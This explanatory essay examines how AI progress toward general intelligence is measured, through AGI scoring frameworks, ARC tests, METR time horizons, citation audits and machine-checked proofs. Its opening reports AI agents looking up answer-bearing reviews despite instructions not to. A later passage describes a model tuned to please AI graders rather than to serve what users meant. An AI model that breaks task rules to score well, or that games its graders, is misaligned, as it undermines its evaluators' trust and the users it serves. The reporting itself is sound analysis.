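A model that can search the web may not need to have memorised the answer. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to draw conclusions from medical studies. The agents searched for the Cochrane reviews that contained the expected answers, despite instructions not to. Jung and colleagues keep adding questions as Cochrane publishes new reviews, which makes it harder for models to rely on memorised answers but doesn't stop an agent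 from looking up the latest review.

Memorisation can't account for all the results, because a literature review has no single correct text to memorise, and a model that avoids fake citations has to name works that exist. The choice of findings may distort the results more than memorisation does, because developers are most likely to know about and fix widely cited failures. Obscure failures may well last longer than these 50 did.

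### Why fake references are still increasing

Invented citations are becoming more common in journals, even if the newest models rarely produce them. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The team counted a reference as fabricated if they couldn't find its title in any of four large databases. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

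Topaz's team later examined 500,000 papers in physics, chemistry, engineering, computing and materials science. The Spider's Web article *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 in early 2026. Two experts checked 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious.

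The total number of fabricated references is much less certain than the trend. Topaz's biomedical audit found 4,046 over three years. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates 146,932 for 2025 alone, from an audit of 111 million references. Yin's audit included preprints, which authors post before journal review, but a gap this large probably also reflects different ways of counting.

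Topaz suggests that fake references have increased because more people use language models, including older ones. He told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app had added a fake citation to one of his own papers while he was using it to polish the text. The citation got through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

Publication delays explain part of the apparent conflict with Queen and Zou. Biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors submitted many of the early 2026 papers in 2025, long before the newest models in the study came out. Neither audit proves that AI caused the increase, and The Decoder mentions companies that mass-produce fake papers as another possible cause. But if AI is the main cause, the rate should start to fall as authors move to newer models.

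How soon that happens depends on how fast people switch models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports a finding by Vercel, which gives software developers access to many AI models, that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of release. But 20% of teams still used Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, making it one of the most widely used paid models. People who rely on whatever model a free app provides may well switch more slowly than these developers.

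### What a list of known flaws is worth

Of the 50 findings, 22 are false of current models and 17 overstate the failures that remain. The other 11 still hold at roughly their original strength or more.

Recently published findings may describe older models. Turner cites an April 2026 paper reporting that doctoral students did better than generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, but the AI was GPT-4o, from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 AI studies, includes a February 2026 paper on learning assistants that used the same model family, by then about 634 days old. It also includes a December 2025 paper on finance exams whose newest model was about 21 days old, which shows that long delays are avoidable.

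An old list of failures also misses new ones, such as a model saying "no" because the user was hoping for a "yes", which few people worried about in 2023. Some failures may also return after they seem to have gone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought was in the past. That is one commentator's opinion, but it's a reason not to assume that every trend will continue with the next release.

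Out-of-date knowledge, unlike miscounting letters, is a failure that no new release can remove for good.

The strongest current models are the right ones to test when judging how far AI has come. When deciding whether to trust an answer about a benefit, the right one to test is the model that gave it, along with its search tool and its memory of the user. In both cases, a new test is often cheap enough to replace the old list. Parikh's tests that don't involve coding agents cost a median of three cents per model.

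## How do researchers measure the distance to general intelligence?

Re-testing old failures shows which ones remain, but not how far a model is from general intelligence. To measure that distance, researchers need something to compare the model with, usually some kind of human, and a way to combine results on very different abilities. Both choices greatly affect the measurement because today's models are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

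### A well-educated adult as the yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities. These abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by checking which mental skills correlate in people's test results. Most major IQ tests follow the same theory.

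| Ability | What testers look for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing essays, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving problems that no learned routine fits | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
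| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so both results describe older models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two, and newer models seem to have no official total score.

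Out-of-date knowledge, hallucination and forgetting affect the total in three places:

- **Memory storage (10 points).** Testers tell a system something, then ask about it in a new session after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences. In one example, the user has changed employers. A woman on a carer's benefit could run the same check by telling her assistant about a better-paid job and asking about the benefit a week later.
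- **Hallucination (4 of the 10 points for memory retrieval).** With search turned off, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got 0.
- **Current affairs (1 of the 10 points for general knowledge).** Testers ask, for example, who the US president is, and leave search on.

GPT-5 earned at most one of these 15 points. Only the current-affairs point depends on up-to-date facts, because SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change over time. A system that named the right president but gave last year's rate for every benefit might still get full marks.

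Hendrycks and colleagues award no points specifically for the quality of advice. They give two points for understanding what other people know and believe, and part of their common-sense score depends on moral judgement. A good adviser needs both, but no task requires a model to notice that someone has left out an important symptom or to tell them something they don't want to hear. The researchers chose to measure basic mental abilities and left out the specialised know-how that people use in their jobs.

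Some progress would also leave the total unchanged, because many of the points depend on passing a threshold. A developer who cut a model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA from 40% to 10% would gain nothing. Newer models may well have passed this threshold. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 2% of the AA-Omniscience questions in October 2026, and if it did as well on SimpleQA, it would earn all four points. But a model could also pass by answering none of the questions, because the hallucination test doesn't require any right answers.

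### Adding up uneven scores

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores together, so a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. They warn that a system that scored 90% in total but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%.

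Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the averaging itself is wrong. An ordinary (arithmetic) average adds the ten scores and divides by ten. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

One zero makes the product zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0%. This score is hardly more useful than the ordinary average, because a model that is perfect at nine abilities but scores zero on another gets the same result as a model that can do nothing.

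Fourati's compromise uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*)

*M*(*p*) is the ordinary average at *p* = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. The coherence score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

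The table compares the three methods. It uses the earlier version of the scores that Fourati worked from, in which GPT-5's total was 58%. The last three profiles are hypothetical.

| Profile | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with 1% for memory storage | 58% | 39% | about 36% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 61% | 55% | about 55% |
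| Full marks, but 0% for memory storage | 90% | 0% | about 38% |

Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a full score so that the formula works for negative exponents. This raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 16% but has little effect on the coherence score, which would be about 22% with a true zero.

A greater weakness is that small changes near zero move the coherence score sharply. Raising memory storage from 0% to 1% would add about 12 points, although users would hardly notice the difference. The ordinary average responds too little, since it would rise by only three points if GPT-5 went from no memory to 30% of an adult's.

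How much a missing ability matters depends on the job. Someone who asks one question about the carer's benefit loses nothing if the model can't remember her next week. If she wants an adviser to follow her case for a year, a model without that memory could still be a poor choice, even with full marks in everything else. A single average can't represent both situations, which is a good reason to publish the ten scores separately.

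### Testing a model without its tools

Testers must turn off search and other external tools for the memory-storage and hallucination tests. A score without tools can badly understate what the whole system can do with them, as the news test by Suzgun and colleagues showed.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that tools can hide a weakness. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. For example, developers give a model a huge amount of text to read each time because it can't store what it read yesterday. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work well for tasks where information builds up over days or weeks. Search similarly makes up for unreliable recall, but it can't find experiences that nobody has written down.

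This defence is weak for benefit rates. Well-educated adults look them up rather than memorise them, and a system that reliably does the same has no defect that matters to the person asking. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept this for current affairs, where they allow search.

The case for testing AI without tools is stronger for questions about a user's own circumstances, which no public web page contains. Saved notes can help, but they go out of date too. Tool-free tests help find the cause of such failures, but testers also need to leave the tools on to judge what a whole system can do.

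### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed rating AI systems by level rather than by percentage. They grade how well a system performs and, separately, whether it performs at that level in one narrow field or across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
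| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

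A general system at the top level would be an artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues suggest it might also do things people can't, such as communicate with animals. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what many people mean by AGI.

The scale is demanding for advice because it compares models with skilled adults. A model that answers questions about benefits would have to match a typical benefits adviser, not a typical member of the public. The definition of generality also includes learning new skills and knowing when to ask a human for clarification or help. Chatbots lacked that second ability in many medical conversations.

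But *Levels of AGI* is a classification and has no set of tests. It also doesn't specify how many tasks a system must master to count as general. This makes it hard to place an uneven system. AI has solved mathematical problems that no human had managed to solve, which is superhuman performance on those tasks. Yet GPT-5.4 usually misjudged the urgency of psychiatric cases that weren't emergencies. Such a model could be placed several levels higher or lower depending on how many weak fields the assessor overlooks. The scale has no separate requirement for current facts, so an assessor would have to include time-sensitive questions among the tasks.

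### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

All of these measures give credit for things a model learned in training. The computer scientist François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is better understood as how efficiently a system learns something new. He built the ARC tests on this idea.

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can look at a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

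ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small interactive games. The model gets no instructions, so it has to try out actions, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The games involve no language and need almost no outside knowledge. The score also depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, so a system that eventually wins by trying everything scores badly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* reported that humans could solve all the games, while leading models scored under 1%.

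Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the model. His post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

The standard setup is better for comparing models because each model works under the same conditions. The adapted setup comes closer to showing what a complete system can do, though part of its extra 30 points may reflect what the people who adapted it knew about the test. Even on the standard setup, the rise from under 1% to 70.3% is very large.

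A model can solve these games without long-term memory. It can keep a game's rules in the text it is reading and lose them when the session ends. It could therefore score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and zero for memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

This also undermines some evidence for the coherence score. Fourati notes that GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is much closer than its ordinary average to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. But unrelated percentages can match by chance. Under Fourati's formula, a model with a zero for memory storage can't score more than about 38%, while ARC-AGI-2 has no such limit. If GPT-6.2 Astra still has a zero for memory storage, its coherence and ARC-AGI-2 scores are at least 57 points apart.

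ARC-AGI-3 deliberately doesn't test whether a model's facts are current, so that a model with a better memory for facts wouldn't have an advantage. It doesn't test advice either, because its games have a definite way to win and no one misdescribes the problem or hopes for a particular answer.

### How long a task can a model complete?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

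As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *b*.

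To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8. If *b* is 1, the answer is *h*/4. A 50% horizon of 16 hours then goes with these others:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% | about 51 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

A hypothetical job with four equal stages, all of which must go right, can help explain why the figures fall so fast. A model with an 84% chance at each stage would complete the whole job about half the time (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50). It would succeed more than 80% of the time only if the job were one stage long.

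The first two rows match estimates for Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives its horizon as 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours at 80%. The 95% and 99% rows are only illustrations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

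Marcus objects that a 50% success rate tells us nothing about reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. He is right that few people would accept that rate from a lawyer or doctor. However, a model that succeeds half the time overall can still be consistent on many individual tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could identify the first group in advance could rely on GPT-5 for those tasks.

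The horizon has grown quickly. Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours |
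| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one working week |

Faisal (2026) gives the value for GPT-6 Astra in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the technology site The Information. He doesn't state the success rate, but METR usually uses 50%. He also reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth each year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper.

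The recent values are much less precise than the older ones. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show its limit. From May 2026, METR warned that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The human times were also uncertain, because METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

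### From test tasks to real work

METR's tasks also differ from most jobs in that a program can score every task automatically, none involves dealing with other people or agents, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. Witkin's main criticisms in *Against the METR graph* are that the tasks are unrealistic, which Witkin credits METR with admitting, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

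Advice about a carer's benefit differs on all three counts. The adviser has to get missing facts from the woman, no program can mark the advice, and she may lose her benefit if a mistake in the advice leads her to take the job. METR's tasks also come with the information needed to do them, so a long time horizon isn't evidence that a model will notice an outdated rate.

METR warns that a horizon of eight hours wouldn't mean that AI could automate every job. The human times it uses are closer to a new hire's than to those of somebody who already knows the project. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

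OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates for the company's coding agents on real research tasks. Fitting METR's curve to these rates gives a rough time horizon for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
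| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are weaker because they extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the table. However, Naam also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising its success rates to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. For Google he gives about nine minutes. He calculates that estimates based on METR's test are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

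Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. An expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than METR's testers, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside OpenAI. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Vague instructions and broken tools can spoil short tasks as well as long ones, which would explain why reliability improved so little. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as their trust in them grew.

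Success depended as much on the type of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs its models.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks, like personal advice, have no answer key to train against, so the results are probably a better guide to the quality of models' advice than the time horizon is.

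### Beyond human level

Even a perfect measure of human-level ability would be little help in judging how far a system is from superintelligence. GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025 because the hardest questions were at the level of school competitions and undergraduate courses. A model that could prove a theorem no mathematician could prove would get the same score. Likewise, people can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, so full marks don't show how a model would do on games that no person can solve.

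*Levels of AGI* has a level above all humans, but it ranks systems without measuring the distance between them. A system that slightly outperforms every human would get the same rank as one that far outperforms them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires an intellect that *greatly* exceeds humans, and a ranking can't show whether a system meets that requirement.

Time horizons seem more promising because they have no maximum score. But METR needs to know how long a task would take a person, and it can't measure that for a task nobody has ever completed. METR also counts only work that can't easily be split up, whereas a project that takes a thousand people a year usually consists of parts that they can do separately. This makes its time horizon hard to compare with the standard of Genewein and colleagues, who require a superintelligence to outperform large organisations.

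The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one general score for each model, without needing to time people on the tasks. Naam reports that, among the models METR tested, a rise of about five points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Researchers can use such an index to compare the pace of progress from year to year, but it doesn't show how many more points a superintelligence would need.

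## Do these gaps show that superintelligence is far away?

No test measures how far away superintelligence is, so people often judge from their own experience of chatbots. If a woman reads in a chatbot's answer that her carer's benefit is £80, months after the government raised it to £84, she may reasonably doubt that the chatbot's developer is close to building superintelligence.

She first argues that current systems aren't superintelligent because they give outdated or unreliable answers in some fields. This follows from Bostrom's definition, which requires breadth. But her next step, that these systems are far from superintelligence, also requires the premise that the missing abilities are hard to build.

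The word "far" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a system lacks a great deal, or that developers will need many years to close the gap. In March 2026 the leading models lacked nearly all the abilities that the games in ARC-AGI-3 measure, but most of that gap closed within eight months.

### Which failures count as evidence

The best argument for the woman's conclusion is about learning and noticing mistakes, more than any particular wrong answer. A trainee benefits adviser who gets a client's earnings limit wrong will remember it and advise later clients better, whereas a released model can repeat the same mistake with every user until its developer trains a new one. An intellect that can't retain a lesson from one day to the next seems to lack something basic, however much it already knows.

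Noticing mistakes matters because long projects give a system many chances to make them. Suppose a project has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes the project only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it also catches and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, each step goes right 99.9% of the time, and the project succeeds about 90% of the time. So a system that judges its own answers poorly is at a disadvantage in almost any field, not just in conversations about benefits.

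The usual reply is that a brilliant expert would also be out of date after a year without news. That is a fair defence of a model that doesn't know a new welfare rate, but not of one that fails to suspect a change or needs the same correction the next day. A welfare lawyer back from a year at an Antarctic base could quote last year's rate without anyone thinking her less intelligent. But she knows how long she has been away, so she would probably check the rate before advising anyone, and she would need to look it up only once.

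Tools fill some of these gaps. A system that reliably looked up benefit rates would have no weakness in that area. But a search tool can't make the system ask about the woman's earnings, and many of the worst failures in medical conversations also came from not asking for relevant information.

One way to weigh a failure as evidence is to ask how much likelier it would be if superintelligence were far away than if it were near:

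odds of "far" afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the failure if far ÷ chance of the failure if near)

The numbers here are invented. A model without search will almost certainly give some outdated benefit rates whether superintelligence is far away or near. If the chance is 99% when it is far away and 98% when it is near, seeing this failure hardly changes the odds. A system with search might fail to ask about earnings when the answer depends on them. If the chance of this is 80% when superintelligence is far away and 50% when it is near, seeing it moves even odds to 1.6 to 1 in favor of "far", a probability of 62%. The second failure is much better evidence than the first, but it is still far from proof.

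*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating AI research and soon becoming superintelligent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI is a "normal technology", powerful but slow to change society. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes an expectation both sides share that, before any strong AGI arrives, AI will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If both sides expected such failures, seeing them in 2026 can't do much to settle the argument.

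The sceptics also don't base their case on disappointing models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood that view. But they do take unreliability seriously. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their co-authors propose measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

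### Ordinary engineering, a breakthrough or a new paradigm

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which Khoja co-wrote. For each ability, it estimates whether closing the gap would take ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift as large as the pretrained Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

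| Gap | Evidence in 2025 | What they expected it to need |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about space in images | GPT-5 got 71% on part of a test, people 89% | Ordinary engineering |
| Judging whether a video is physically possible | The best models barely beat chance | Probably ordinary engineering |
| Solving picture puzzles | Top models did 15 to 40 points better with a text description | Ordinary engineering, mainly on vision |
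| Remembering a layout while moving through it | GPT-4o got 39%, GPT-5 60%, still below people | Ordinary engineering |
| Speech and sound | A start-up's voice models beat those of the largest companies | Ordinary engineering |
| Hallucination | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of questions, Claude models far fewer | Ordinary engineering |
| Learning that lasts | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A breakthrough |

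They put nothing in the paradigm-shift group. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. To pass 95%, a model with full marks in the other nine abilities would still need more than 5 of the 10 points for memory storage, so the forecast depends mostly on progress in continual learning.

A year later, the expectation about hallucination looks broadly right. In ten months, Google cut its models' hallucination rate on the same AA-Omniscience questions from 88% to 15%, without any obvious new paradigm. However, Khoja and Hiscott took the low rates of Anthropic's models as a sign that the problem was tractable, and in October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had a far higher rate than Google's models. The two tests differ, so this isn't strictly a reversal, but it suggests that a developer can know how to reduce hallucination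 and still release a model that guesses a lot.

The memory breakthrough hadn't reached any released model by late 2026. Khoja and Hiscott had called memory the most uncertain gap and set no date for closing it, so a year without a breakthrough is not strong evidence against their view.

Frequent releases can partly hide the problem. If a company releases a new model every few months, trained on text up to a few weeks earlier, the model will soon be up to date on most new laws and benefit rates. But it won't have been trained on this woman's experience of her appeal, because that isn't in any public text. The same goes for the habits and unwritten rules that a person picks up in a job.

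Even if a model closed every gap in the table, the quality of its advice would still be largely untested, and the model could be close to superintelligence or far from it.

### Why a theorem is easier to check than advice

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof and a version in Lean, software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

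Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the claimed proof. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. That proof used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain needed to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he wasn't yet expert in the parts it had worked out.

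He published only the Lean code, about 175,000 files, because a machine-written prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long. Several mathematicians, including Andrew Sutherland of MIT, ran the code and found no errors, although at that point nobody understood the proof, according to Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann*. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its mathematical library soon declared full confidence in the proof. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026).

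Mathematicians could establish that the proof was right before they could follow it. Lean can't confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that themselves, along with whether anyone had slipped in an extra assumption. But the statement is much shorter than the proof. Lean couldn't check a 250,000-page argument for turning down a job, so nobody could accept one without following it.

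Automatic checking also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. A simple version gives each attempt a learning signal equal to its score minus the average. If 2 of 100 attempted proofs pass, the average is 0.02, so the passing attempts get +0.98 and the others −0.02. No human has to read the proofs, so a developer can repeat the process on enormous numbers of problems.

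Checking helps again once the model is in use. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts is correct is over 99%. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. Still, people can get a correct proof from a model that is wrong 99 times out of 100, because they can use Lean, a proof checker, to identify it. Without a checker, someone who chose one of the 500 attempts at random would be right about 1% of the time. The same technology can therefore solve a famous problem and still be a poor source of a single unchecked answer.

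A flawed checker loses most of this advantage. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of good advice and 10% of bad advice, and only 1% of the drafts are good. Then 0.9% of all drafts are good and accepted, and 9.9% are bad and accepted, so only about one accepted draft in twelve is good. If the developer trains on that checker's scores, it will mostly reward bad drafts.

A program could check parts of the woman's question, such as the current rate or whether a given salary ends the benefit. It couldn't check whether she should take the job, because the result may take a year to appear, nobody will learn what would have happened had she refused, and the right advice depends on things she may not have mentioned. Her rating of the conversation is easy to collect, but people rate flattering replies higher. Newsroom America similarly notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is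 ill-defined or slow to confirm, and gives choosing a research direction as an example.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to illustrate the contrast. Mowshowitz, who reviews new models on his blog, says it has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant. At Every, a company of 30 people, nobody who tried the model went back to it, and the team found it stopped too soon when asked to build a whole piece of software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

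Not everybody shares these opinions. Several users praised Astra for mathematics and other hard problems, and one said it had finished a project after two months of work with another model. The post also quotes SemiAnalysis results in which Astra scored 37.6% on alignment, against 9.3% for the previous best model, largely because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. The score is still low, but the improvement suggests that developers can improve some kinds of judgement once somebody finds a way to score them.

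Much therefore depends on how far gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that these gains carry over better to methods than to goals. It reports that Claude can work out how to solve a vaguely specified engineering problem and can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The woman's adviser needs much the same judgement to work out what she needs to know.

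### AI research is speeding up

AI's poor judgement might not delay superintelligence much if people can supply the goals while AI does most of the other research. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for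 perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate varies considerably with the method and the models included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across alternative methods, and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

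METR's figure is also much smaller than the gain that staff reported for themselves. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model put themselves at about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were right about some tasks, the company as a whole would speed up less. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged:

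overall speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/12)

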